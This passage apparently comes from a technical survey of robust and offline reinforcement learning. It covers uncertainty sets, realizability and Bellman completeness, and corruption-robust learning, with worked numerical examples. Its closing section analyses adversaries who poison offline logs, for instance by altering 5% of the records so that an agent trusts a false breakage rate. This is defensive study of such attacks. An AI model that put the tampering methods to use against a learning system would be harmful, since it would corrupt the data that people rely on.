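If exactly one button always works, all three sets for the panel contain the true environment. Their guaranteed returns of 0, 2.37 and 4.29 are all valid, though the lower two are loose. If each button works half the time, the two-kernel set excludes the true environment. The agent then keeps pressing whichever button seemed to work after the first press, and earns 2.37 instead of the guaranteed 4.29. If neither button works, the agent earns nothing, and only the sa-rectangular set includes that case.

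The same contrast arises between states. Suppose a drone flies west to deliver a parcel and then returns, with the wind constant throughout. In a full east wind, the outward flight succeeds with probability 0.9 and the return with probability 0.4. In a full west wind, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9, and they vary linearly for winds in between. The lowest probability of completing the trip is therefore 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A product set, which lets the adversary choose the wind separately for each flight, gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If staying at home is worth 0.3 and a completed trip is worth 1, an agent with the product set stays at home. It loses at least 0.06, but its worst-case guarantee still holds.

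The looseness can be much greater when many states are uncertain. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares a ball with the smallest box around it and shows that the ball's share of the box's volume shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows. In ten dimensions the share is about 0.25%. But the volume ratio overstates the effect on the guarantee. If ten small errors matter equally, the adversary can push each one to the full radius in the box but only to 1/√10 of the radius in the ball, so the box allows a loss about 3.2 times as large.

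Ellipsoidal uncertainty sets have a statistical advantage over rectangular ones. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) note in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* that with plenty of data, the smallest confidence regions are ellipsoids. The corners of a rectangular set represent large errors in every state at once, and chance errors from separate observations rarely occur together like that. An ellipsoid leaves out those corners, so it suits sampling noise. But errors with a shared cause do occur together, so an ellipsoid does not protect against a log from the wrong machine, which can be wrong about every state in the same direction.

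### Two gates and one heat wave

In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) restrict the rectangular set by allowing at most D states to depart from the nominal model. Each state still has its own uncertainty set. Setting D = 0 gives ordinary planning, and setting D to the number of states gives the full product set.

Suppose a plant has two safety gates in a row, and a loss occurs only if both fail. Each fails with probability 0.01 normally and 0.2 under stress. The agent receives a reward of 1 for running the plant and a penalty of 100 for a loss, or it can decline to run and receive 0.

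| Assumption | Worst chance of a loss | Value of a run |
|---|---|---|
| No gate is stressed | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| At most one gate is stressed | 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 | 0.80 |
| Product set | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | −3.00 |

The agent running the plant allows for only one deviation. If hot weather stresses both gates, the chance of a loss is 0.04, 20 times the agent's worst-case estimate. The product set gives exactly 0.04, because the heat harms both gates. It was too cautious for the drone, because a wind that hinders one flight helps the other.

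Mannor and colleagues justify their limit with a theorem about states that deviate independently. If A is the expected number of deviations and L = log(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the actual number is at most

A + (L/3) × [ 1 + √(1 + 18A/L) ].

For 100 states that each deviate with probability 0.01, and δ = 0.1%, this comes to 7.7, so a limit of seven is enough. Suppose instead that a heat wave, which has a 1% probability, shifts all 100 states together. Each state still deviates with probability 0.01, but the chance of more than seven deviations is now 1%, ten times what the theorem allows. Raising the limit even to 99 would leave that chance at 1%.

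Independence is reasonable for some faults, and Mannor and colleagues state it as a condition. But it can fail in their examples of deviations that an agent would notice, which are a storm on a helicopter's route and a market crash. A storm can cover many parts of the route, and a crash can hit most of a portfolio.

Limiting the number of deviations doesn't always make planning easy either. Mannor and colleagues prove that if the adversary must fix the deviating states in advance, finding the best policy is NP-hard, even when each state's uncertainty set is only a line segment. They can solve a second version, in which the adversary decides as it goes and the agent sees each deviation afterwards. The planner adds the number of deviations left to the state and works backwards from the last step, comparing the nominal outcome at each step with the worst outcome that uses up one deviation. This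 version is more cautious because the adversary can wait to see where the agent ends up, but a common cause can still produce more deviations than the limit allows.

### Modelling the common cause

*Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) uses r-rectangular sets to model what causes deviations instead of counting them. In two numerical examples, the paper's factor-based policies had better worst-case and nominal rewards than policies planned against s-rectangular sets, and also did better in empirical tests. An optimal policy for an r-rectangular set never needs to act at random, which makes it easier to explain to the people who carry it out.

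These gains depend on the weights, which the method treats as known. Goyal and Grand-Clement compute the factors from the estimated nominal kernel, so an error in that kernel's structure carries over into the set. Suppose a designer assumes that two gates of the same make have exactly the same failure probability, somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1. If the real figures are 0.05 and 0.06, the truth is outside the set, and widening the range would not include it. The guarantee still holds, because the set's worst case of 0.1 for both gates is worse than the truth. But if the second gate fails with probability 0.3, the chance of a loss, which requires both gates to fail, is 0.015, above the set's maximum of 0.01. A designer who adopts a factor model therefore needs evidence that the probabilities are linked as assumed, as well as evidence for the range.

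### When the search misses the worst case

Even if a linked set contains the true environment, the guarantee can be false if the computer fails to find the worst case. A search that stops early returns the policy's value under some other kernel, which is at least as high as the worst-case value and usually higher.

The drone shows how this happens. Let q run from 0 for a full west wind to 1 for a full east wind. The chance of completing the trip is

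(0.5 + 0.4q)(0.9 − 0.5q).

This is 0.45 at q = 0, rises slightly to a peak at q = 0.275, and then falls to 0.36 at q = 1. A search that starts at q = 0.2 and always moves downhill ends at q = 0 and returns 0.45. If staying at home is worth 0.4, the agent flies, and in an east wind, which the uncertainty set includes, its chance of success is only 0.36.

Li and colleagues offer two ways to deal with this. The first adds random noise to each step so that the search can escape such traps. It can find the worst case with an average error as small as desired, but the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain parameters. The guarantee for a single run is also much weaker, since an average error of 0.01 implies only that the run's error is below 0.2 with 95% probability.

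Their second method is a faster local search with a limit on its error. They work with costs, where a missed worst case makes the cost look too low. In terms of value, the result can exceed the true worst case by at most

M × (2ε + N),

where ε is the search's tolerance. N, the degree of non-rectangularity, measures how much more damage the adversary could do, to a first approximation, if it could choose separately in every state. It is zero for an s-rectangular set. M is the largest ratio between the visits to a state under two kernels in the surrounding product set. The theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other, which excludes a machine that breaks for good. Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026), in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, say that a correction of this kind may be necessary in their setting too.

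Subtracting the error term makes the promise safe again, but it removes any advantage the linked set had over the surrounding product set. The argument behind the limit also applies to the worst case over the product set, so the corrected promise can never be higher than the product set's own. For a single drone trip, N is at least 0.25, so subtracting it reduces the reported 0.45 to 0.20 or less. A designer who needs a safe figure can get 0.20 directly from the product set. The local search still shows that the true worst case is no higher than 0.45.

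Kumar and colleagues study sets that may be easier to search. Their sets put one overall limit on the size of the error across all states and actions, and the adversary decides how to divide it. Each way of dividing it gives an sa-rectangular set, and the whole set is the union of these. They derive

promised value = nominal value − γ × max of [ (k·v)(d·b) / (1 + γ k·v_b) ].

Here b is the division of the error among the states, k is the direction in which the error shifts probability, and v and d are the nominal values and visit counts. v_b is the discounted total of b accumulated under the policy from each starting state. For the running machine, with nominal p = 0.05 and an error of 0.03, the formula gives 6.90 − 1.08 = 5.81, as before.

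Kumar and colleagues argue that the standard hardness proof does not apply to these sets because it needs many separate constraints. This leaves open how hard the problem is for these sets. They also assume a radius small enough that every member of the set is a valid kernel. Since the ball is symmetric, a set centred on p = 0.05 can't extend beyond p = 0.10 without including negative probabilities, so under this assumption it can't contain a true p of 0.3.

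A search can also fail on the policy side of the max-min problem, by missing the best policy. Several earlier papers claimed that gradually improving a policy against its worst case would always approach the best policy, for any closed and bounded uncertainty set. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, disprove this with an example that has three states and two kernels. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1, but every small change to the first raises its worst-case cost. This can happen because a change that lowers the cost under one worst-case kernel may raise it under another. Kitamura and colleagues also prove that finding a nearly optimal policy can be NP-hard even when the set is a short list of kernels and evaluating a policy is easy. Gradual improvement works for sa-rectangular and r-rectangular sets, provided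 every state has some chance of being the starting state. Whether it works for s-rectangular sets is an open question, although dynamic programming solves those problems.

This failure is much less dangerous than missing the worst case. As long as the set contains the true environment, the chosen policy's cost is at most 0.505, so anyone who relies on that figure is safe. They have only missed a policy whose worst-case cost is one fifth as high.

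## Realizability and Bellman completeness in offline learning

Many offline learners fit a Q-function directly to the log without estimating a kernel. The Q-function gives the value of taking an action in a state and following a policy afterwards. When there are too many states for a table, the learner searches a class of functions, such as all linear functions of some chosen features or all neural networks of a certain size. A pessimistic learner of this kind needs assumptions about the class instead of the assumption that the uncertainty set contains the true kernel.

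Realizability is the assumption that the function class contains the true Q-function. Bellman completeness is the assumption that applying one Bellman update to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Realizability can be enough for a program that predicts house prices, because its data contain real prices. A value learner doesn't observe the values it is trying to fit, so it builds its targets partly from its own estimate of the next state's value, and the function that produces this estimate could be any function in the class.

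### A penalty at every step

The algorithm of Jin and colleagues works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the Bellman update of the values it has just computed, subtracts a penalty Γ, and picks the action with the highest result. The promised value is a lower bound in the event that Γ covers the error of the estimated update everywhere. In that event, the penalized estimate is also never more than 2Γ below the exact update, which gives

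loss compared with the best policy ≤ 2 × [expected sum of Γ along the best policy's path].

If the best policy takes ten steps with an average penalty of 0.03, the agent loses at most 0.6. Large penalties on other paths don't affect this bound.

To show that the event is likely, Jin and colleagues assume a linear MDP, in which every next-state probability is a linear function of known features φ(s, a). The expected next value is then linear in the features too, whatever function supplies the next values, so the exact update always belongs to the linear class. Completeness comes free with this assumption. The penalty is

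Γ(s, a) = β √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ ),

where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the log, and β sets the confidence level. If every state-action pair has its own feature, this is β/√(n + 1) for a pair that appears n times. The penalty measures how much relevant data there is. It doesn't measure how far the exact update lies from the class, which is zero in a linear MDP but may not be elsewhere.

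### Keeping every function that fits

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism to whole value functions. For each policy, they form a version space of all functions in the class whose estimated Bellman error is small. They define the policy's promised value as the lowest value that any of these functions gives at the starting state. The agent picks the policy with the highest promised value.

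The obvious estimate of the Bellman error can reject the true function. It averages the squared difference between f(s, a) and the recorded reward plus the discounted value that f gives the next state. Suppose a starting state leads with equal probability to a good state worth 1 or a bad state worth 0, with no discounting, and half the log describes the starting state. The true function gives the three states 0.5, 1 and 0. It is off by 0.5 whenever the starting state is recorded and exact at the other two states, so its average squared error is 0.125. Another function that gives them 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 is off by 0.25 everywhere, so its average squared error is only 0.0625. More data would not change this, because the true function's error comes entirely from the randomness of the next state.

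Xie and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of that randomness:

score(f) = average of [f(s, a) − r − γ f(s′, π)]² − min over g in the class of average of [g(s, a) − r − γ f(s′, π)]²

Here f(s′, π) is f's value for the next state s′ when policy π chooses the action. The function g is fitted to the targets computed from f. The best g is the true function in both cases, which gives a score of 0 for the true function and 0.031 for the rival. With enough data, the agent now keeps the true function and rejects the rival.

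The proof uses the two assumptions in different places. Realizability ensures that the true function passes the test, since its score is zero apart from sampling noise. Completeness ensures that a function with a low score really has a small Bellman error, because only then can g match the exact update of every f. For any policy the log covers, Xie and colleagues bound the loss, up to a constant factor, by

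[ V_max √( C log(|F||Π|/δ) / n ) + √( C (ε_F + ε_FF) ) ] / (1 − γ).

|F| and |Π| are the numbers of functions and policies, V_max is the largest possible value, and C measures how much Bellman errors can grow between the log and the states that the policy visits. ε_F and ε_FF are the mean squared errors in realizability and completeness. More data shrink only the first term. With a discount factor of 0.9, C = 4, exact realizability and a typical completeness error of 0.01, the second term is 0.2.

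Checking every policy is too slow in practice, so Xie and colleagues also give a faster algorithm that adds a multiple of the score to the predicted value instead of using a strict cutoff. In general, its error shrinks only as the fifth root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes 32 times as much data instead of four.

### When an update leaves the class

A small example shows how incompleteness affects each method. A job goes to machine A or machine B. Either machine needs a setup step, which gives no reward, and then a run, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Without discounting, the expected return before setup is 0.5 for each machine. The log contains a great many setups of both machines and runs of A, but few runs of B.

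During the run, the agent estimates each machine separately. During setup, the designer chose the class of functions that assign 0.5 + w to A and 0.5 − w to B, where w can be any number. The class contains the true values at w = 0.

Suppose the penalty method estimates both runs correctly at 0.5, then subtracts 0.2 for B, where data are scarce, and almost nothing for A. The exact Bellman update for the setup step is then 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. No function in the class has these values, because in every one the values for A and B sum to 1. With equal data on the two setups, the closest function has w = 0.1, which gives 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The penalty for the setup step is close to zero because the log has so many setups. The agent therefore values a job on machine A at 0.6 when it is worth 0.5. If it could earn 0.55 by turning the job down, it would still accept and earn 0.05 less on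 average.

Caution about B has raised the promise for A. Jin and colleagues need the penalty to be at least as large as the error in the fitted update, but at A the error is 0.1 and the penalty is near zero. More runs of B would help, because they would shrink the penalty that pushed the update out of the class, but more setups would not. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) makes the same point about linear classes, which can be Bellman complete and still not contain an update once the agent has subtracted a penalty from it.

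The version space gives the opposite result. Suppose the few runs of B are compatible with any value from 0.3 to 0.7. For each of these values, some setup function is the closest in the class to the exact update, so its score for the setup step is zero. The functions that pass assign A values from 0.4 to 0.6, and the agent uses the lowest, 0.4. This lower bound is valid because the true function is among those that passed, but it is lower than the data on A justify, so the agent would turn the job down for an alternative worth 0.45.

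With a version space, incompleteness alone only makes the agent too cautious, but a failure of realizability can make its guarantee false. Suppose a run is worth 0.8 on cold days and 0.2 on hot ones, 80% of the logged runs were on cold days, and each function in the class assigns the same value to every day. The best fit is 0.68, and with unlimited data and a tight cutoff it is the only function left. On a hot day, the agent guarantees 0.68 and gets 0.2. To lower the guarantee to 0.2, the cutoff would have to allow a squared error of 0.23, which rules out very little when all values lie between 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that setting the cutoff correctly requires knowing ε_F.

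### Problems that no algorithm can solve

Several theorems show that, in general, no algorithm can do without completeness unless some other assumption takes its place.

Ordinary regression works if the true function is linear in the features and the data cover every direction of the feature space. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that offline learning can still need about (d/2)^H samples, where d is the number of features and H the number of steps, even if the Q-function of every policy is linear in the features and the data cover the feature space as evenly as possible.

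Their construction multiplies a tiny reward. Each step has k = d/2 ordinary states and one special state, whose feature vector is the sum of the k ordinary ones divided by √k. If each of those k feature directions is worth v, linearity makes the special state worth √k × v. One action in an ordinary state leads to the next step's special state, so values grow by a factor of √k with every step back from the end. The log contains all the ordinary states but none of the special ones, and the missing rewards are in the special states. With 20 features and ten steps, the growth factor is about 100,000. To learn whether the policy is worth about 1 or nothing, the agent has to detect an average reward of 0.00001 at the last step through noise of size 1, which takes about ten billion samples.

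The environment has only about d × H states and two actions, so its size does not explain the difficulty. The log covers the features but not the states that the policy visits. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore assume concentrability, meaning that no policy visits any state-action pair much more often than the pair appears in the log. They show that realizability is not enough even under this assumption.

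A simplified version of their idea uses a warehouse with a million numbered machines. The agent can take a machine from a dispatcher, who draws only from some of them, or accept a sure 0.375. The log has records of which machines the dispatcher sent and separate records of tests on machines drawn from the whole warehouse. A successful machine earns 1 and a failed one nothing. Machines that the dispatcher never uses may also be returned to the maker during a test, and the log doesn't record what a returned machine is worth. Two worlds are possible:

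| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of machines the dispatcher uses | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Chance that one of these succeeds | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Chance that any other machine is returned | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Value of a returned machine | 0.5 | 1 |
| Value of every machine | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Test results: success, returned, failure | 15%, 30%, 55% | 15%, 30%, 55% |

The class needs only two functions, one for each world, and one of them is always exactly right. Every machine the dispatcher uses has a fair chance of appearing in the tests. But the agent can tell the worlds apart only by linking records of the same machine. With 100 dispatches and 100 tests, the expected number of machines in both lists is 0.01, so the agent has to guess whether to use the dispatcher.

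The full theorem has similarly mild conditions: there are two actions, the function class has two members and contains the Q-function of every policy, and no policy visits a state-action pair more than 16 times as often as it appears in the log. Any algorithm with fewer records than roughly the cube root of the number of states still loses a constant fraction of the maximum possible value in some environment.

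The trouble comes from data about states that no policy can reach, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. They prove a similar result for logs in which every recorded state is reachable. There, the data needed grow with the number of states, or else exponentially with the horizon or the concentrability limit.

These theorems concern the accuracy of a value estimate or the loss compared with the best policy, and a pessimistic lower bound on value can still hold in both constructions. In the warehouse example, an agent that keeps both functions calculates a lower bound of 0.30 for the dispatcher, so it takes the certain 0.375. That is the better choice in world 1, but in world 2 it yields 0.075 less than the dispatcher would. An agent that kept only one function could calculate a lower bound of 0.45 for the dispatcher, choose it, and receive 0.30.

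### Merged states and complete runs

The two functions in the warehouse example treat all machines alike, which in effect merges them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia et al., 2024) shows that when an agent can rely only on realizability, the amount of data it needs to evaluate a policy depends on how well the log covers a merged environment. This environment groups states that no function in the class distinguishes and averages the transitions out of each group over the log.

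In the merged warehouse, a dispatched machine is returned 30% of the time, which never happens in the real one. The log has no record of what a returned machine is worth, so it doesn't cover the merged environment at all, even though it covers the real one well. Jia and colleagues also prove that coverage in the merged environment can worsen exponentially with the number of steps, even when real coverage is good.

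Logging complete runs would solve the warehouse problem, since every tested machine would be one that the dispatcher had sent, but it doesn't solve the general problem. Jia and colleagues show how to convert any hard example whose recorded states are distributed like a policy's visits into a hard example with complete runs. Their result rules out efficient evaluation when the class contains the Q-function of the evaluated policy but perhaps not those of other policies.

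Complete runs do help if the class contains the Q-function of every policy. Che describes a 2024 result by Tkachuk and colleagues for linear classes and logs that cover all policies. Their algorithm replaces the one-step target with the rewards from several recorded steps plus an estimate of the later rewards, and chooses the number of steps so that the target stays within the class. It needs about C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε² runs to come within ε of the best policy, where C is the concentrability limit. With C = 2, ten steps, ten features and ε = 1, that is more than a trillion runs, before constant factors. The growth is polynomial, which meets the theoretical standard, but the bound gives no practical assurance for a log of ordinary size. Che suspects that covering a single good policy would be enough in this setting, but knows of no proof.

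### The cost of being nearly complete

Real classes are at best approximately complete. The usual measure of the shortfall is the inherent Bellman error ε, the largest distance between the Bellman update of any function in the class and the nearest function in the class. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study linear classes and logs that need to cover only the policy the agent is compared with. Their algorithm's loss is at most

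coverage of that policy × a polynomial in d and H × ( √ε + 1/√n ).

An error of 0.01 therefore enters the bound as 0.1, before the other factors multiply it. Halving this part of the loss requires an error four times smaller. Golowich and Moitra prove that no algorithm can improve on the square root, even with two steps, two features and unlimited data. The bound of Xie and colleagues also contains a square root, but of squared errors, so that loss is proportional to the error itself. The difference is that Xie and colleagues measure completeness for every policy considered, while Golowich and Moitra measure it only for updates that use the best action.

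The proof of the lower bound relies on choices between nearly tied actions. At the second step, the agent chooses between two actions with features close to (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The log is enough to determine the weight on the second feature, but not whether the weight on the first is +1 or −1. Choosing each action half the time cancels the first feature and removes the risk.

Consider an example with ε = 0.01 and ten states in a row. The second feature is 1.01 for one action and 0.99 for the other in the first state, and the gap widens steadily to 1.1 and 0.9 in the tenth. An agent that mixes the actions evenly loses 0.01 in the first state and 0.1 in the tenth. To avoid the larger loss, it has to switch from even mixing to a firm choice somewhere along the row. But neighbouring states are so similar that an inherent Bellman error of 0.01 doesn't determine which of them the agent will reach,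 so any difference in its behaviour between neighbours exposes it to the unknown first feature. Spreading the change over the nine gaps still leaves an exposure of about 0.11 at each, so the agent loses roughly 0.1 whether it makes the change or keeps mixing evenly.

An agent that can collect its own data avoids this square-root loss, and its loss is proportional to ε. Ordinary value iteration also avoids the square root when the log covers the whole environment. In Golowich and Moitra's example, the log covers a good policy that is not the best one. It is an open question whether the square root is still unavoidable when the log covers the best policy.

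Outside linear classes, even exact completeness may not be enough. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves a lower bound using a class of four functions. The class is Bellman complete because the best final action is worth 1 under all four functions, so updates from the last step are identical. The functions differ in which action that is, and the log covers only part of the environment.

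### What can replace completeness

An agent can learn how to reweight the log instead of fitting values. If 10% of logged steps took place in hot weather and the new policy would take 30% of its steps there, each logged hot step should count three times. The policy's value is the average of reward times this density ratio, divided by 1 − γ. Zanette (2023), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, notes that such methods avoid Bellman completeness but need assumptions about the class of weights, such as that it contains the true ratio. This assumption can be demanding in the warehouse, because the true ratio is zero for machines that the dispatcher never uses. The class therefore has to include a function that identifies those machines, which is the information the agent lacks.

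Weights can also stabilize value fitting. Fitted Q-evaluation repeatedly computes the Bellman update of its current estimate and finds the closest function in the class. For example, two states might both lead to the second and earn no reward, while the class gives them the values w and 2w. The correct w is zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, the update gives both states 1.8w, which is outside the class unless w = 0. If the log contains the two states equally often, the closest function has w multiplied by 1.08, so any initial error grows 47-fold in 50 rounds. A policy that starts in the first state spends nine tenths of its discounted visits in the second. Weighting the regression by those visits multiplies w by 0.92 each round, so the error shrinks toward zero. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) takes this approach. Its performance is limited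 by how well the agent can estimate the policy's visits.

Zanette keeps the unweighted method and asks how badly completeness fails. Let β be the largest fraction of any function's Bellman error that the class cannot capture:

β = max over f of [ distance from the update of f to the class / distance from the update of f to f ].

This lies between 0, for a complete class, and 1. Provided the class contains the true function, Zanette proves that the error of the estimated value is at most

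1/(1 − γ) × 1/(1 − β) × √( C log(|F|/δ) / n ).

Under the new bound, incompleteness slows learning, whereas earlier bounds included an error that no amount of data could remove. At β = 0.7, the new bound is 3.3 times as large as for a complete class, so reaching the same guarantee takes about 11 times as much data. This fits the two-machine example, in which more runs of B fix the problem.

At β = 1 the bound is infinite. The warehouse is such a case, because the function for the wrong world is the closest function in the class to its own Bellman update. The score therefore cannot rule that function out. Zanette's theorem covers estimating a fixed policy's value. Zanette expects the argument to extend to pessimistic learning, but the paper doesn't work out the extension.

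### Can the conditions be checked?

A designer can check whether the log covers the features. Xie and colleagues point out that this requires only the logged feature vectors, whereas concentrability depends on where policies would go in the real environment. But Wang and colleagues' construction passes the feature check perfectly, so the check is informative only together with completeness, which is much harder to test.

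Completeness concerns exact Bellman updates, and the log contains only noisy samples of them. The score of Xie and colleagues corrects for the noise by assuming completeness, so it cannot be used to test whether completeness holds. Zanette cites a proof that no method can accurately estimate the mean squared Bellman error without completeness. β has a definite value in every problem, but calculating it requires the real transition probabilities. Finding a function with a score of zero doesn't establish realizability either. The class that ignored the weather contained such a function, and the function's predicted value on hot days was more than three times too high.

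Researchers have recently looked for weaker properties that data can confirm. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires that, among states to which the agent assigns similar values, the average prediction match the average Bellman update. An agent can estimate the mismatch from the log and correct its predictions, without realizability or completeness. But a calibrated function can still be wrong about the states the agent can actually reach. In world 1 of the warehouse, the function that gives every machine 0.45 is perfectly calibrated, because it assigns 1 to both success and return, which together make up 45% of test results. The machines that the agent can actually get are worth 0.30.

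*Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) gives calibration guarantees that don't assume Bellman completeness. Its bound for refining estimates with complete observed returns doesn't assume it either, but the bound for refining them with one-step targets includes the inherent Bellman error. Observed returns avoid this error term because they contain no estimate of the next state's value, but the designer needs runs of the policy in question to get them.

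Enlarging the function class is the usual remedy for a poor fit. It makes realizability more likely but can make completeness worse, because the class must then also contain the Bellman updates of the added functions. For example, a class that contains only a policy's true Q-function is complete for that policy, but adding one incorrect function can make it incomplete. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives this as one reason why choosing a class from offline data is so difficult.

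The same survey describes a way to build a complete class. The designer lists possible MDPs, computes the Bellman update of every function in the class under every MDP on the list, adds the results to the class, and repeats this for about as many rounds as the effective horizon. With 100 MDPs and ten rounds, a class that starts with one function can grow to about 10²⁰ functions. The data requirement depends on the natural logarithm of that number, which is about 46, so it grows far less than the class does.

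The method works if the true MDP is on the list, which is the same containment premise. Suppose every model of the machine on the list has a breakage probability of at most 0.08. The class contains the updates for those models. But if the real probability is 0.3, the true update of a function that values a working machine at 5.81 is 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 5.81 = 4.66, and the class may not contain a function with that value.

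## Poisoned and corrupted datasets

False records can mislead an agent even when its function class satisfies realizability and completeness. Jin and colleagues assume the records are accurate, but sensors fail, and someone may alter the records to make the agent fail, an attack known as poisoning.

### Two measures of corruption

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a model of data corruption from robust statistics. An adversary inspects a clean log of N records and replaces up to εN of them with arbitrary ones, and the learner sees only the altered log. The model also covers accidental corruption, since no accident does more damage than the worst replacement of the same number of records. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) applies the model to logs of human preferences, with ε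 below one half.

The fraction of records corrupted, ε, does not reflect how much each record was changed. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) instead use ζ, the sum over all records of how far the corruption shifts the Bellman update. In a one-step problem with 10,000 records, changing 500 rewards by 1 and changing every reward by 0.05 both give ζ = 500, but ε is 5% in the first case and 100% in the second. Their adversary also acts while the data are being collected, so a false next state alters the rest of that run.

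### A confidence set around the wrong value

Suppose the machine's true breakage probability is 0.12, so that fast running is worth 4.81 and slow running 5. An engineer logs 10,000 fast steps with 1,200 breakages, and an adversary changes 500 of the breakages, 5% of the log, into uneventful steps. The observed rate is now 0.07. Hoeffding's inequality for a single probability gives a 95% interval that extends

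√[ log(2/0.05) / (2 × 10,000) ] = 0.0136

on either side, from 0.056 to 0.084. The agent runs the machine fast, promises 5.7 and gets 4.81.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, which averages out as records are added, but the bias from the adversary's changes remains. With a million records and the same 5% altered, the interval would shrink to between 0.069 and 0.071, and the promised value would rise to 6.09.

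Altering 5% of the records can move a frequency by at most 0.05, so the designer can widen the interval by that much at each end. The interval then reaches 0.134 and the worst case for fast running is 4.54, so the agent runs slowly. The extra width does not shrink as more data arrives.

### Why rare records are the weak point

Corrupting the same share of records has a larger effect when only some of the logged steps were fast. If 10,000 of 100,000 steps were fast, 5% of the log is 5,000 records, enough to erase every breakage. Lowering the observed breakage rate for fast steps to 0.07 takes only 500 records, or 0.5% of the log.

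Zhang and colleagues derive from this a lower bound on the loss of any algorithm. With S states and A actions, some state-action pair makes up at most 1/(SA) of the log. An adversary that can corrupt a fraction ε of the log can shift that pair's average reward by SAε by corrupting only its entries. Suppose another action's reward lies halfway between the true average and the altered one. The learner can't tell whether the log has been corrupted, and whichever it assumes, it loses SAε/2 per step if it is wrong. With 20 states, two actions, ε = 1% and ten steps, the loss is 2 out of a maximum return of 10.

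For a linear MDP with d features and H steps, the bound is proportional to dHε, even if the adversary changes only rewards and the learner chose which data to collect. The dependence on d surprised people who knew robust statistics, where the error in estimating a mean need not grow with the dimension. A reinforcement learner has to estimate many separate averages from one shared log, and the adversary can concentrate on corrupting one of them. Once d reaches 1/ε, the adversary can control every record of the rarest kind.

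### Robust regression and a larger penalty

Zhang and colleagues modify the ordinary penalty method by enlarging the penalty and replacing least squares with a robust regression routine, whose error stays bounded when a fraction ε of the data is arbitrarily corrupted.

If the log covers every feature direction, the penalty is unnecessary. The loss is then at most a sampling term that shrinks as 1/√N plus a constant times

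(σ + H) H² ε / ξ,

where σ is the noise in the rewards and ξ measures coverage of the worst-covered direction. The corruption term survives unlimited data. Since ξ is at most 1/d, the term is of order H³dε at best, which matches the lower bound in d and ε but is larger by a factor of H².

With poorer coverage the agent needs the penalty, whose new part is

H √ε × √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ ).

Here Λ is built from the average of φφᵀ over the log, not the sum used in the ordinary method, so this part of the penalty doesn't shrink as records accumulate. In a tabular problem, it equals H√(ε/ν) for a state-action pair that makes up a share ν of the log. For the machine's log of fast steps, ν is 1 and the penalty is 0.22H, although altering 5% of the records can shift the estimate by only 0.05H. The resulting bound on the loss also grows as √ε. A tighter known penalty, Hε/ν in a tabular problem, becomes very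 large in linear problems with poor coverage. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether another penalty would do better.

### Why the agent has to be told ε

The penalty contains ε, so the algorithm must be given ε or an upper bound on it. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable without full coverage. In their example, action A makes up a fraction ε of the log and always earned a reward of 1, while action B earned 0.5 on average. If the log is clean, A is better, but an adversary with budget ε could have changed every A record from 0 to 1. Any algorithm that reliably learns the best action from clean data must choose A here, and if the records were changed, it gets 0.5 less reward on average than it would from B. An agent that could still experiment would try A a few more times to check.

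The same dilemma arises with the machine. With unlimited data and an observed rate of 0.07, p could be 0.07 or 0.12. If p is 0.07, running fast is worth 6.13, which is 1.13 more than running slowly. If p is 0.12, running fast is worth 0.19 less than running slowly. To minimize expected loss, the agent should trust the log unless the chance of tampering exceeds about 86%. But an agent that trusts the log promises 6.13 and may get only 4.81, and people who rely on that figure cannot detect the problem from the data.

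With full coverage the algorithm runs without knowing ε. Its user still can't work out how large the loss might be.

### Weighting records by how much company they have

Ordinary least squares needs a confidence radius that grows as √ζ if it is to keep the true function inside the set. Ye and colleagues reduce this by giving record i a weight of 1/σᵢ² in the regression, where

σᵢ² = max( 1, uncertainty of record i / α ).

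A record's uncertainty is high when few other records resemble it. In the tabular case with equal starting weights, it is 0.5 for a state-action pair recorded four times and 0.01 for one recorded 10,000 times. Since each record's uncertainty depends on the weights of the others, the algorithm recomputes all the weights until no σᵢ² more than doubles from one round to the next. The radius then grows as αζ plus a sampling term, so a small enough α limits the effect of the corruption.

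The weights limit how much an isolated record can affect the estimate, which is the weakness that the lower bound exploits, but they don't identify false records. The fast steps in the machine's log all resemble one another, so they get the same weight and the estimate stays at 0.07. Lower weights also make the log count as fewer records. With α set for ζ = 500, the penalty on the estimated probability is about ζ/n = 0.05, ignoring constants. This is the same widening as before, and it also requires knowing how much corruption there was.

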